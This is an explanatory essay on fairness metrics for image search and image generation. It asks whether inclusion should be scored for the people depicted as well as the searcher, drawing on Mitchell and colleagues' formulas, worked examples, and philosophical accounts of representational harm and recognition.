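# Should inclusion in image search and image generation be measured for the people shown, as well as for the person searching?

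## Who has a stake in a picture of people, and what does inclusion mean for each of them?

In research on image search and image generation, inclusion is a measure of how well a set of pictures represents people. Researchers usually measure it for the searcher, the person who types a query or prompt. If a seventy-year-old woman looks for pictures of scientists and finds women of roughly her age and skin tone, the set includes her. A formula scores that likeness, but it doesn't measure inclusion for the scientists shown.

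*Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first formal measure of this kind. It includes a set of images for the query "construction worker" that shows people of several genders and skin colours. The men are doing realistic, modern building work, while the women and people of other genders appear in nostalgic historical images, as toys or clip art, or as bystanders. Real search results have looked similar. According to the UMBC university news page *Professor Matuszek's Research Highlighted in Various News Publications*, researchers studying a major search engine kept finding images of female construction workers in midriff-baring flannel and jean shorts, and named this the "sexy construction worker problem".

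Mitchell and colleagues label their set diverse in gender but "without inclusion for women", which could mean the women searching or the women shown. Their measure scores a set for the person searching. The set should therefore score badly when a woman types the query and rather well when a man does, since he finds men like himself at real work. In both cases, the set shows women as the same toys and clip art.

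### How a query becomes a set of pictures

A stock library sells licences to use ready-made photographs. Photographers and agencies upload their pictures with captions and keywords, and the library matches customers' queries against those words. Before anyone searches, somebody has decided whom to photograph, what they wear, what they are doing, and which words to attach to the picture.

An image search engine mostly points to pictures that other people have published. Google says its search has three stages: programs called crawlers download text and images from the web, the company analyses them and stores the results in an index, and it then returns whatever in the index is relevant to a query. The pictures come from bloggers, news outlets and stock photo sites, according to Google's *1000 Words About Images* (2012). Google identifies what a picture shows from the surrounding text, computer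 vision, and the "alt text", a short description that website owners add for people who cannot see the image. A picture of a woman in a hard hat therefore appears in results for "construction worker" largely because of what someone wrote next to it.

A text-to-image generator makes new pictures instead of finding existing ones. Its developers train a model on a very large number of images paired with text. Many of these models start from random noise and remove it step by step until the image fits the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different image, so ten requests for a construction worker produce ten different workers. What the workers wear and whether they are shown working depend on patterns in the training images and on any adjustments the developers made afterwards.

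### The parties

Researchers have traditionally judged search systems by what the searcher gets out of them. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, observed that people are now also "the ones being searched". Pictures involve more than these two groups. For example, a designer finds a stock photograph of a woman in a hard hat for a building firm's recruitment brochure.

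- The searcher is the designer, who wants a usable picture and may or may not care to see someone like herself.
- The audience is everyone who later opens the brochure. The searcher often does not know who they are. Mitchell and colleagues build their own worked example around a person choosing stock images for a presentation to an unknown audience.
- The supplier is the photographer, agency or website the picture comes from, and wants it seen and paid for.
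- The photographed individual is the woman herself, who may be a hired model and may never have laid a brick.
- The group is whoever viewers take her to represent: women, women in the building trades, perhaps an ethnic minority. Its members were not at the shoot, and most of them will never see the brochure.

"The people shown" can mean both the individuals in a picture and the group they are taken to represent, and the interests of the two can differ. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a long survey of fairness in search and recommendation, retell the case of a search engine that displayed a row of photographs under the heading "Famous Cherokee Indians". Most of the celebrities in it had no documented Cherokee ancestry or affiliation. The mislabeling probably did the celebrities little harm. It did more harm to the Cherokee nation, because searchers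 came away with a false idea of what being Cherokee means.

No photographed individual has a stake in a generated image, unless the prompt names a real person. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) notes that such images often match no particular individual, and sometimes do not clearly show one race or ethnicity. The supplier's stake also weakens. The same paper argues that when a system answers from web material without sending anyone to the websites, their owners may get no exposure, and a photographer whose pictures were used to train a generator seems to be in much the same position. The searcher, the audience and the group still have a stake. Because nobody was photographed, any claim on behalf of the people shown has to be made for the group.

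### Diversity, inclusion and harm

Diversity means how closely the mix of social groups in a set of images matches a target mix that somebody has chosen. If the target for "CEO" is 30 per cent women, a page of ten chief executives with three women among them meets it. Mitchell and colleagues use the term only for characteristics tied to social power, such as gender and race, and call other variety heterogeneity. Google PAIR's *Measuring Diversity*, a 2021 web explainer written partly by the same people, shows why. Its example has two sets of doctors, one varied mainly in shirt colour and the other in gender, that score the same on the targets chosen for them, though in most uses the mix of genders matters much more.

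The arithmetic does not determine what the target should be. Ekstrand and colleagues ask whether results for "CEO" should mirror the heads of the Fortune 500, all chief executives or the general population, and leave the question open.

Inclusion is harder to define, partly because the term comes from the study of organisations, where it refers to people's sense of belonging and their ability to do their best work. Mitchell and colleagues begin with a saying from human resources, that diversity is an invitation to the party and inclusion is an invitation to dance. The people to include are the guests, who in a set of images are surely the people shown. Their other example is a building, which is inclusive when wheelchair users can get around it much as everyone else does. This suggests that the person to include is the searcher, who uses the search engine as others use the building.

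Inclusion of the searcher is how well a set of images represents the person who asked for it. For example, someone who types "best hairstyles 2019" may or may not find hair of their own texture. The score for this kind of inclusion runs from −1, when the searcher finds the images stereotypical, to 1, when they are a good match. Inclusion of the people shown is how authentically and respectfully the images portray them and the groups they belong to. The construction worker images fail women in this second sense, no matter who typed the query.

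These two notions rest on a plainer distinction between the head count, which is how many members of a group appear, and the manner of depiction, which covers their role, pose, dress, setting, dignity and everything else about how they appear. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recounts a 2016 case in which a Google Images search for "three black teenagers" led to police mugshots, while "three white kids" brought up mostly happy children. A head count could not have detected the problem, because the searcher had asked for black teenagers and got them. Google replied that its results reflect what is on the web and how people there describe it. Given how the index works, that is a fair account of where the mugshots came from, but it is irrelevant to whether the results wronged anyone.

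*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's image results with American employment figures. The proportions of men and women were fairly close. For an occupation in which half the workers are women, one would expect about 45 per cent women in the pictures. But people whose gender fitted the stereotype of the job tended to look more professional, and less inappropriate, than people whose gender did not. The University of Washington (2015) reported that volunteers also tended to rate pictures that matched the majority gender in an occupation as more competent and trustworthy, and were more likely to choose them for a hypothetical business presentation. Searchers can therefore pass on skewed depictions to their audiences even when the proportions of men and women are nearly right.

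Representational harm means portraying a group falsely or demeaningly, or leaving it out altogether. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of cultural sensitivity in text-to-image models, distinguishes it from allocative harm, in which a system denies people jobs, welfare benefits or other goods. The harm done by the mugshots was representational, since they did not directly deny anyone a job.

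Such harm takes several forms. A single picture can demean someone, but other harms emerge only across many pictures. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, cite research in which image labels described women as "smiling" or "beautiful" and men as "leaders" or "engineers". There is nothing wrong with describing a woman as smiling, but the pattern is harmful. They also count absence as a harm, though it isn't visible in any picture. Absence includes cases where a system gives one group the symbols of a more dominant group, so that the first group is nominally present but nothing distinctive about it remains.

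For *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South probed image generators for harmful output. One participant, from the Indian state of Karnataka, found that a request for a bride in an Indian marriage produced only North Indian ceremonies. Another prompt was for an Indian child playing in a construction setting, and the images showed Indian children working on building sites. Everyone in the pictures was Indian in both cases, so counting the Indian people shown would not reveal either problem.

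### Fairness to the people an item is about

Research on search and recommendation already considers the people shown. Ekstrand and colleagues divide those with a claim to fair treatment into consumers, who use the system, providers, who create or supply the items, and subjects, whom the items are about. In image search, these are the searcher, the supplier and the people in the picture. Fairness to the people in the picture is called subject fairness. Their standard example is a search for "CEO", where many systems' results over-represent white men. The women and non-white people left out suffer no immediate material loss, but the results give searchers a false impression, which reinforces the stereotype and may limit people's opportunities later.

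Subject fairness can be measured in much the same way as provider fairness. A photographer and the woman she photographs are both attached to the same item, so a metric that measures whether pictures by women get their share of attention can do the same for pictures of women. This is harder in practice because catalogues often record who made an item but much less reliably record who is in it, so someone has to add those labels, by hand or with software.

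Fairness to subjects also resembles diversity, since both require a wide range of people in the results, but the motives differ. Search engineers have generally wanted varied results for the searcher's sake. A person who types "python" may be a programmer or a herpetologist, and a mixed page serves either. Fairness to subjects requires variety for the sake of the people in the pictures, even where the searcher would have been content without it.

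Subject fairness differs from provider fairness in how it treats time. Only one picture can hold the top position on a page, so no single page can be fair to every photographer. Researchers therefore tend to add up a provider's exposure over many searches, so that a photographer who loses out today can make up for it tomorrow. Suppose ten people search for "CEO" and each gets ten pictures, with a target of three women per page. Seven of the searchers see only men and three see only women. Thirty of the hundred pictures are of women, which meets the target on average, and an agency that supplied all thirty has had its full share of exposure, even though seven searchers saw no women.

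This does not work for the subjects, because seven out of ten searchers see a page on which every chief executive is a man, and the all-female pages go to other searchers. Ekstrand and colleagues conclude that alternating diverse and non-diverse lists, which might be acceptable for providers, may not satisfy subject fairness. Each list has to be good enough by itself, so evaluations should measure how bad the worst lists are, alongside the average or instead of it. The same reasoning seems to apply to how people are depicted, perhaps more strongly, because a dignified picture on one person's screen does not make up for a mugshot on another's.

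Most of this work, however, still only counts how many people from each group appear. A page of results for construction workers could meet its target for women on every search even if all the women shown were toys. Mitchell and colleagues recognize a similar limitation in their own measure. They imagine a set of pictures of people of several ethnicities, in which every group except the searcher's own is stereotyped. Their inclusion score does not reflect the stereotypes, because it compares the pictures only with the searcher. They say it may be desirable to apply the measure to the people the pictures represent, but they do not develop the idea.

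Should inclusion in image search and image generation be measured for the people shown, as well as for the person searching?

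## How is inclusion measured for the searcher, and what happens when the measure is turned on the people shown?

Mitchell and colleagues score inclusion first for one person in one picture, then combine these scores for a whole page of results. The calculation uses a query (such as "scientist"), the images returned for it, and a description of the searcher by attributes like gender, age and skin tone. The description need not match a particular person, so a designer who wants a search engine to include older dark-skinned women can compute the score for those attributes even if no such woman ever types the query.

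### Building up the score

An image contains one or more items, usually people, though an object such as a pair of high heels can count because it may suggest a woman. The search system normally gives each item a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how well it answers the query. In a photograph of a laboratory, the woman at the microscope is highly relevant to "scientist", and the man mopping the floor behind her is barely relevant. If the system judges relevance less accurately for some people than for others, that error carries over into the inclusion score.

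Each item also gets a representativeness score, from −1 to 1, for how well it fits the searcher on one attribute. The simplest version gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so when a woman searches, every result showing a woman scores 1 on gender. A finer version gives partial credit, since a 70-year-old searcher may feel closer to a 60-year-old scientist than to a 20-year-old one. Stereotypes and other bad portrayals get negative scores.

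An image's inclusion score combines these numbers. If the image shows only one relevant person, the score is that person's representativeness. If it shows several, Mitchell and colleagues leave the choice open, and one could use either the middle score among them or the highest. Suppose a woman finds a photograph of five scientists, one of whom is a woman. On gender, the highest score is 1 and the middle score is 0.

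Mitchell and colleagues then combine scores across the searcher's attributes and across the images in the set. They borrow three rules for this from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

- The average rule, which they call utilitarian, adds up the scores and divides by their number.
- The worst-case rule, which they call egalitarian, ranks sets by their lowest score. If two sets tie, the second-lowest score decides.
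- The geometric mean, which they call Nash inclusivity after the economist's bargaining rule, multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. It rewards a high total, but one very low score pulls it down sharply.

### Choosing two scientists out of three

In the paper's worked example, the searcher is a 70-year-old woman with skin type 6, the darkest on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use. She wants pictures of scientists for a presentation. Three equally relevant pictures are available, each showing one woman, and the system has to pick two.

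| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person shown | woman, type 5, age 31 | woman, type 4, age 23 | woman, type 3, age 47 |
| Gender score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Skin score | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Age score | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Lowest score | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The skin and age scores use the formula 1 − distance ÷ maximum, where the maximum is 6 for skin type and 100 for age. The scientist in image 1 is 39 years younger than the searcher, so her age score is 1 − 39/100 = 0.61.

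The formulas printed in the paper do not give these figures. For skin, the printed formula subtracts from the maximum instead of from 1, so the scientist with type 5 skin would score 6 − 1/6, or about 5.83, on a scale that ends at 1. For age, the printed formula divides the distance by the maximum, so the score rises with the age gap between two people. The scientist of 47 would get 0.23, and a scientist of exactly 70 would get 0. These are presumably misprints, but anyone who programs the measure from the text will get wrong scores.

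Combining the images in pairs gives the following.

| | Images 1 and 2 | Images 1 and 3 | Images 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.77 | **0.79** | 0.74 |
| Lowest score | **0.53** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.75 | **0.76** | 0.72 |

The average and the geometric mean favour images 1 and 3. The worst-case rule favours images 1 and 2, because image 3's skin score of 0.50 is the lowest number in the table. The choice of rule therefore decides whether the searcher gets the scientist nearest to her in age or one with darker skin, but the calculation can't determine which she would prefer.

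The result also depends on the order in which the scores are combined. Mitchell and colleagues describe a Black woman who asks for film recommendations and gets half films starring Black men and half films starring white women. If we take her best match on race across all the films, and then her best match on gender, she scores 1 on both. If we instead give each film the lower of its two scores, every film gets 0, because each matches her on only one attribute. Only the second method captures the fact that no film stars a Black woman, which gives her good reason to feel left out.

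None of the scores for the three scientists depends on what the women are doing. If the pictures showed them at a fancy-dress party instead of in a laboratory, every score would stay the same, as long as the system still classified the pictures as relevant.

### Negative scores

The scale runs down to −1 to allow for stereotypes, but matching cannot produce a negative score, because 1 − distance ÷ maximum is never less than 0. Mitchell and colleagues offer one formula that goes below zero, for insulting queries. If someone types "jerks" and sees people like themselves, the match counts against the set because the query is an insult. For a neutral query like "scientist", a negative score has to come from a person who looks at the image and objects to it. They seem to accept this, since they call the person looking at the results "obviously the arbiter" of whether the results stereotype them.

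The geometric mean can be misleading or undefined when some scores are negative. If the searcher finds two images fairly stereotypical and each scores −0.5, their product is 0.25, whose square root is 0.5, so the pair scores +0.5, as if she had liked both. Two images at −1 would get a perfect 1. If one image scores −0.5 and the other +0.5, the product is negative and has no real square root. Rescaling every score to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying, then converting the result back, fixes both problems and gives the first pair −0.5. Even then, a single image at −1 gives the whole set a score of −1, however good the other images are.

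Yamani and Baslyman (2024), in *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework*, avoided the difficulty by using only scores from 0 to 1 when they applied the measure to the image generator Stable Diffusion. They asked it for faces of people in six occupations, naming one of six racial categories each time. Instead of real searchers, they used 5,000 personas, each consisting only of a gender and an age between 15 and 65, drawn evenly. They assigned each persona five random pictures for a given race and occupation. For each picture, they multiplied a gender score of 1 or 0 by an age score of the kind above and took the square root. The highest of the five results became the persona's score, which they later averaged with a relevance score.

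A female persona who sees only men scores 0, whatever the men's ages. The method can therefore reveal that a generator draws every software developer as a man, which is a kind of stereotype. But Yamani and Baslyman expect this part of their test to ensure that a model avoids stereotyping, and it is too weak to do that. If the generator drew a female developer in a way that ridiculed her, a female persona of the same age would still score 1.

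### What the survey tested

Mitchell and colleagues also ran a survey to see whether their definitions fit how people use the words. They recruited respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them pairs of stock image sets. Both sets in a pair showed the same one of eight occupations: computer programmer, scientist, doctor, nurse, salesperson, janitor, lawyer or dancer. Each set was designed to be diverse and inclusive, only diverse, only inclusive, or neither. Respondents chose the set that was more diverse, or more inclusive, with respect to gender or skin tone, or answered that the two were about the same. The researchers filtered out automated and inconsistent answers, which left 491 valid responses.

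The sets designed to be both diverse and inclusive won the most comparisons on both questions, and the sets designed to be neither won the fewest. Inclusive-only sets did better on inclusion than on diversity, as intended. Diverse-only sets also did better on inclusion, though by a smaller margin, and the definitions give no reason to expect this. Men tended to find the diverse-only sets more inclusive than diverse, while women tended to find them equally inclusive and diverse.

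That is decent evidence that people separate the two ideas, at least roughly, and that the answer depends on who is looking, but it is thin evidence for the formula. Respondents judged which set was more inclusive "with respect to" gender or skin tone, not how well it represented them, and the paper does not specify whom the inclusive sets were meant to include. The researchers recorded respondents' age and gender but not their skin tone, so they could not check whether people with dark skin judged the skin-tone questions differently. They also did not compute scores such as 0.81 for the sets and compare them with the ratings. *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics for Subset Selection* (Google Research, 2020) states in its abstract that human judgements of example images "are correlated with the defined metrics", which is more than the published survey shows. None of the questions concerned how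 the pictures portrayed the people in them.

### Putting the people shown in the searcher's place

In four sentences under the heading "Inclusion within Instances", Mitchell and colleagues suggest applying the measure to the people shown, but they give no formula. The most obvious approach, putting the person shown in the searcher's place and running the same calculation, fails because it compares each person with themselves. For a woman in a photograph, gender matches and the distances in age and skin type are zero, so she scores 1 on every attribute and under every rule. So does everyone else in every picture, including the female construction workers shown as toys and clip art in the earlier example.

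If we instead compared her with everyone in the set, scoring each person shown by the share of people who belong to the same group, a search engine would get the highest score by showing only one group. Ten pictures, five of men and five of women, would average 0.5, since each person matches half the set. Seven men and three women would average 0.58, and ten men would average 1. In general, the average is the sum of the squares of the groups' shares.

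We therefore have to judge how people are portrayed instead of matching attributes. The scale can still run from −1, for an image that demeans or stereotypes the person in it, to 1, for one that portrays them, and people like them, authentically and respectfully. But somebody has to look at each picture, because portrayal can't be calculated from the distance between attributes. Researchers already collect similar judgements. For *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), twelve student volunteers rated generated images from 0, for no stereotype, to 5, for an extreme one. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), leaders of disability communities rated images from 1 to 5 for how well they matched how the community wishes to be portrayed. A scale of stereotyping covers only the negative half of the range, because a bland figure in plain clothes against a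 white wall may avoid every stereotype of a group without conveying anything true about it.

Two other parts of the calculation need to change. The first score, relevance, makes sense for a searcher who wanted scientists and has no use for the man mopping the floor. But if the cleaners in a set of laboratory pictures always come from the same ethnic minority, his portrayal is the one that needs checking, and discounting him as irrelevant would remove the evidence. The option of taking the highest score in a picture also makes little sense for the people shown. One good match may be enough to make a searcher feel included, but a dignified portrait of the chemist doesn't improve how the cleaner is portrayed.

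Most later work on fairness in sets of images has not taken this approach. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on image generators and found three main ideas of what a fair generator does: show groups in equal numbers, show them in their real-world proportions, or draw every group equally well. Their list of biases includes stereotyped clothing, posture and settings. So researchers record faults in how people are portrayed, but their standards of fairness mostly concern numbers and technical quality.

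In *FINS Auditing Framework*, Cachel and Rundensteiner (2022) devised eleven measures for selected sets of any kind, from job applicants to pictures. Each measure divides the worst-treated group's result by the best-treated group's, so 1 means equal treatment. Some compare how many members of each group appear, and others compare scores that somebody has given those members. A portrayal score could presumably be one of these, but the framework provides no way to obtain it.

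### Would it be enough to ask more searchers?

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of inclusion can differ. A query returns six pictures, each of one person from a different group, A to F. The picture of the person from A portrays them well and scores 1. The other five stereotype their subjects and score −0.5 each. Searchers in this example accurately judge the picture of their own group and ignore the rest.

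A searcher from group A then scores 1. For the people shown, the average is (1 − 5 × 0.5) ÷ 6 = −0.25, and the worst case is −0.5. The unrepaired geometric mean is undefined because the product of the six scores is negative. If the searcher instead averages over all six pictures, counting 0 for each person unlike her, she scores 0.17, and she would score the same if the other five pictures were excellent.

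A sceptic can reply that this doesn't need a new measure, because searchers from groups B to F will report the stereotypes themselves if all six groups are asked. This is right if the groups are weighted equally, since one score of 1 and five of −0.5 average to −0.25, the same figure as for the people shown.

A company that averages over its actual users, though, weights each group by how often its members search. If 95 per cent of the people who type the query belong to A and 1 per cent to each of the others, the average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925. The average now barely reflects the fault, although the pictures are the same. A much milder skew is enough to hide it, because the average is positive whenever group A supplies more than a third of the searchers, even though five of the six pictures are still stereotypes.

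The rule for combining pictures can also hide the fault. Yamani and Baslyman keep only the best of the pictures that a persona sees. Suppose we applied that rule here to a searcher from group B, who scores pictures of other groups at 0 and pictures of her own at −0.5. Her best score would be 0, so the stereotype would not count. Equal weights across the six groups would then give an average of +0.17.

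Yamani and Baslyman's own results give some idea of how much the mix of searchers matters. About half of their personas were women. They also sent a questionnaire to real people, and because 44 of the 51 respondents were Middle Eastern, they analysed only those 44, most of whom were women. In most of the occupations, Stable Diffusion had drawn Middle Eastern people as men. The personas' scores averaged 0.46 for both lawyers and bakers, while the respondents' scores averaged 0.12 for lawyers and 0.18 for bakers. Yamani and Baslyman connect the lower scores with the large number of women who answered, though the questionnaire also used a coarser scoring method, which makes the comparison less clear.

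Ekstrand and colleagues point out another weakness of averages over users, which can improve when badly served people leave. If everyone in groups B to F stops using the search engine, the average among the remaining users rises to 1, and a manager watching the figure would conclude that the service had improved.

The sceptic can still ask searchers without averaging their answers. Wu, Mitra and Craswell (2024), in *Towards Group-aware Search Success*, count a search as successful only if it succeeds for every group of searchers, and they multiply the groups' chances of success together. Suppose one system always satisfies one of two equally large groups and never the other, while a second system satisfies each group half the time. Both average 0.5, but the product is 0 for the first system and 0.25 for the second. Group size does not affect the product, so a group that makes up 1 per cent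 of searchers counts for as much as one that makes up 95 per cent. Google PAIR similarly suggests a worst-case rule for tasks like choosing a panel of speakers, where representing any one category badly may matter more than a good average. A worst-case rule gives −0.5 for searchers from the six groups in the example, whatever the mix.

Much of the sceptic's case therefore still holds. A company that can find searchers from every group, learn which group each belongs to and ask what they think of the pictures will catch most of what a separate measure would catch. But if nobody from group B uses the service, the company has no searcher from B to ask. Personas don't solve this, because a persona consisting of a gender and an age can be matched to a picture but can't supply an opinion of it. Someone must first decide that the picture of the person from B should score −0.5, and whoever does that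 has already measured inclusion for the people shown.

### Interests that searchers do not report

The measure for the people shown adds most where members of a group appear in pictures much more often than they search for them. Unequal access to the technology is one reason this happens. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North were using AI in the first quarter of the year, against 15.4 per cent in the Global South. That gap is far too small to produce the 95-to-1 split in the example, but the mix of people making a particular query can be far more lopsided than the mix of users overall. For instance, most people who ask for pictures of nomadic herders are presumably not nomadic herders themselves.

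Researchers who study generated text normally measure harm to the people it describes, including those who never use the system. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) separates harm to a text's reader from harm to its subject, and notes that an explicit stereotype may hurt a group even if none of its members ever reads it. The paper lists seventeen existing tests of language models, fourteen of which deal with harm to the people the text is about.

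Searchers may also not mind a stereotype. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a query for "work clothing" that returns men's clothes in many colours and women's clothes only in pink. A woman who likes pink feels well served, while one who doesn't finds nothing to wear and is reminded of what people assume about her. If the searcher is the judge, the page is inclusive for the first woman and stereotypical for the second, so its score depends on how many women like pink. The page conveys the same thing about women at work in either case. But the same women's clothes would be an accurate answer to "pink women's work clothing", so even a judgement of portrayal has to consider what the searcher asked for.

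Neither searchers nor members of the same group can fully represent the interests of the individual in a photograph. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) separates harms that arise as soon as someone generates a real person's likeness from harms that arise only when someone distributes it, such as damage to a reputation. A picture can portray women builders admirably and still harm the woman in it, if she never agreed to its use or if an advertiser printed her face beside something embarrassing. Other women who came across the picture would find nothing wrong with it and might well give it a 1. Because the complaint is hers alone, an average over groups leaves it out, however carefully the average is weighted.

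### Faults that no single picture has

So far, each picture in the example has been good or bad by itself. Harms that appear only across many pictures, such as labeling women "smiling" and men "leaders", need a different test. The pink work clothes are another harm of this kind, since one pink jacket is harmless by itself.

Scoring pictures one at a time and then averaging cannot reveal a fault like that. Suppose ten pictures of office life show five men managing and five women assisting them. If all ten people look competent and at ease, and every picture gets a portrayal score of 0.8, then the average and the worst case are both 0.8. To find the problem, an evaluator would need to record the role, dress and setting in each picture and compare the men with the women on those, alongside any score for the single image. Mitchell and colleagues come close to this when they describe stereotyping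 as homogeneity across the results for an attribute, but their inclusion formula has no term for it.

Correcting pictures one by one can make the whole set worse. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, explains that a rule against stereotypes can stop a chatbot from claiming that women make bad scientists. But the chatbot may still rarely mention a woman when asked about notable scientists. The paper also cites earlier research in which reducing harmful single outputs, such as toxic ones, worsened harms that appear only in aggregate.

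The same can happen with the six invented pictures. Suppose the search engine's owners learn that five of them score below zero and delete those five.

| | Six original pictures | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Groups shown | 6 | 1 |
| Score of a searcher from group A | 1 | 1 |
| Average for the people shown | −0.25 | 1 |
| Worst case for the people shown | −0.5 | 1 |

After the deletion, both figures for the people shown are perfect, because groups B to F no longer appear. A portrayal score can't be calculated for someone who isn't shown, so it needs a head count beside it. A head count alone isn't enough either, because the six original pictures exactly met the target of an equal share for each group. The searcher from group A scored 1 both before and after the deletion.

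## Why should the people shown count, and what speaks against it?

Rating how pictures portray people takes time and money, and acting on the ratings may lower the ranking of a picture the searcher would have liked. Anyone who wants a company to do this needs to explain what the company owes the people shown. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several explanations, which support somewhat different measures.

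### Harm through viewers

The most familiar argument is that pictures can give viewers a false idea of a group, as with the search for "CEO". That idea then affects how viewers treat the group's members and what the members expect of themselves.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* gives an example from Kenya, where a common misconception is that educating young blind people matters little because they have few job prospects. The blind community there wants pictures of blind students and blind people with careers, partly to change that belief. A steady supply of pictures of blind beggars would presumably reinforce it, but a sighted designer who found one of those pictures useful would not complain.

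The weak point in the argument is the claim that pictures change what viewers believe. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object that researchers often take this for granted, as if people accept a negative association once they have seen it often enough. Viewers also have their own critical judgement and experience. Experiments on viewers partly support the claim, but how strong the effect is remains an empirical question.

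Chien and Danks think the harm lies in what people come to think and feel. Hostile behaviour is evidence of it, but someone can be harmed without anybody treating them badly. For example, a person may consider fewer occupations, or become anxious about confirming a stereotype. The effect on any one person's chance of applying for a job may be too small to worry about, while the total effect on a group's applications is large. On this view, a score for pictures is only a proxy for the harm. Measuring the harm itself would require something like the questionnaires that psychologists use for distress or social anxiety.

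Others argue that the harm is to the standing of the whole group. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied software that tags images with descriptive words. They argue that this software causes representational harm when it helps to reproduce a social hierarchy, and that the harm affects every member of the group, whether or not they appear in an image.

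Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, try to sort out the disagreement with a distinction from the philosophy of language between what an utterance does and the effects it has. Asking "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and the salt's arrival is an effect of it. Likewise, they treat stereotyping as something a system's output does, and changes in people's beliefs as among the effects. But they also hold that an output entrenches a harmful hierarchy at the moment the system generates it. They write about text and expect the framework to need some adaptation for images.

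If a generator produces a demeaning picture of a cleaner and the user deletes the file without opening it, Chien and Danks would find no harm, because nobody's mind has changed. Corvi and colleagues seem committed to finding some, though it is hard to see what a deleted file could entrench. Their distinction is still useful for measurement, because an evaluator can record that a picture stereotypes someone without waiting for proof of its effects, as long as nobody then presents the score as an amount of harm.

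### Demeaning pictures as a wrong

Recognition roughly means acknowledging other people as having worth and standing. Philosophers who write about it would have reasons to object to a search engine representing female construction workers with toys and bare midriffs, even if viewers were immune to stereotypes.

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people form their identities partly through how others see them, so a contemptuous picture of them can do damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him calling recognition a "vital human need", and cites Frantz Fanon on the psychological harm racism and colonialism did by demeaning people as inferior. Axel Honneth holds that people need love, legal respect and social esteem to relate well to themselves, and that withholding these injures them. Neither argument requires each group to have a distinct culture that needs protection.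 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* separates theories of recognition, which are about justice, from the identity politics of movements that demand rights specific to their group.

Taylor and Honneth still rely on an effect, damage to a person's relationship with herself, so a bricklayer who never sees the search results, or who sees them and laughs, seems to have lost nothing. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser avoids this problem by treating misrecognition as a matter of status. In her view, institutions wrong people when their patterns of value make some people less than full partners in social life, so the bricklayer who laughs has the same complaint as one who is hurt. Her account requires an institution, which would exclude a rude drawing in a notebook but plausibly include a search engine that millions of people use to find pictures of builders.

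In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as unjust treatment. If you injure someone who attacks you without provocation, you harm him without wronging him. Some wrongs may not appear to be harms, and a demeaning picture that changes nobody's mind could be one of them.

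A wrong also needs a wrongdoer. Diberardino and colleagues point out that an earthquake can't wrong anyone, although shoddy construction can turn the damage into a wrong. Software seems more like the earthquake, so the complaint has to be against the people who build and run it. Google's reply about the mugshots, that its results reflect the web, has some force, since perhaps nobody at the company chose to demean black teenagers. It has less force once the company knows about the results and keeps returning them. This is a reason to measure portrayal, because a company that has the figures can't claim it didn't know.

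### People who had no say

The searcher has chosen to take part. Ekstrand and colleagues describe searchers as active, because they can often ask for another set of results, and suppliers as more passive, because they have little control over when their items appear. The people shown usually have even less control. They cannot reword the query, and most will never know that somebody typed it. In the opinion article *How AI Hype Helps Render Women Invisible*, Stamboliev (2026) similarly complains that generated pictures of women favour the makers' instructions over the voice of those depicted.

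The argument is that people who bear the burdens of an arrangement they did not join and cannot leave have an especially strong claim to consideration. Lack of choice proves little by itself, but it adds weight to a complaint when there is already some harm or wrong. A government minister, for example, has no say over most press photographs of her, and it would be worrying if she did.

This argument also supports more than scoring how people are portrayed. If a company rated the portrayal of blind Kenyans without consulting any, blind Kenyans would still have no say in it. Someone persuaded by the argument should want members of the group to do the rating, or at least to have a working complaints procedure.

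### Should the searcher's purpose decide?

If a historian searched for sexist advertisements from the 1950s and a measure of portrayal pushed them off the page, the search engine would be less useful and would hide evidence of how advertisers used to treat women. More generally, one might think that a search tool exists to serve the person using it, and that other people's feelings about the results are irrelevant.

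The historian is right, but her query is unusual in asking for the bad portrayal. Someone who types "construction worker" has not asked for bare midriffs. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) consider only what mix of people an image generator should produce when the prompt doesn't specify one. A measure of portrayal can be limited in the same way, to how a system fills in what the searcher left open.

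A system's purpose also affects which faults matter most. Katzman and colleagues suggest that a social media company might remove certain descriptive words to avoid demeaning people. Developers of image descriptions for blind users might decide that leaving a group unmentioned is worse than sometimes using the wrong word.

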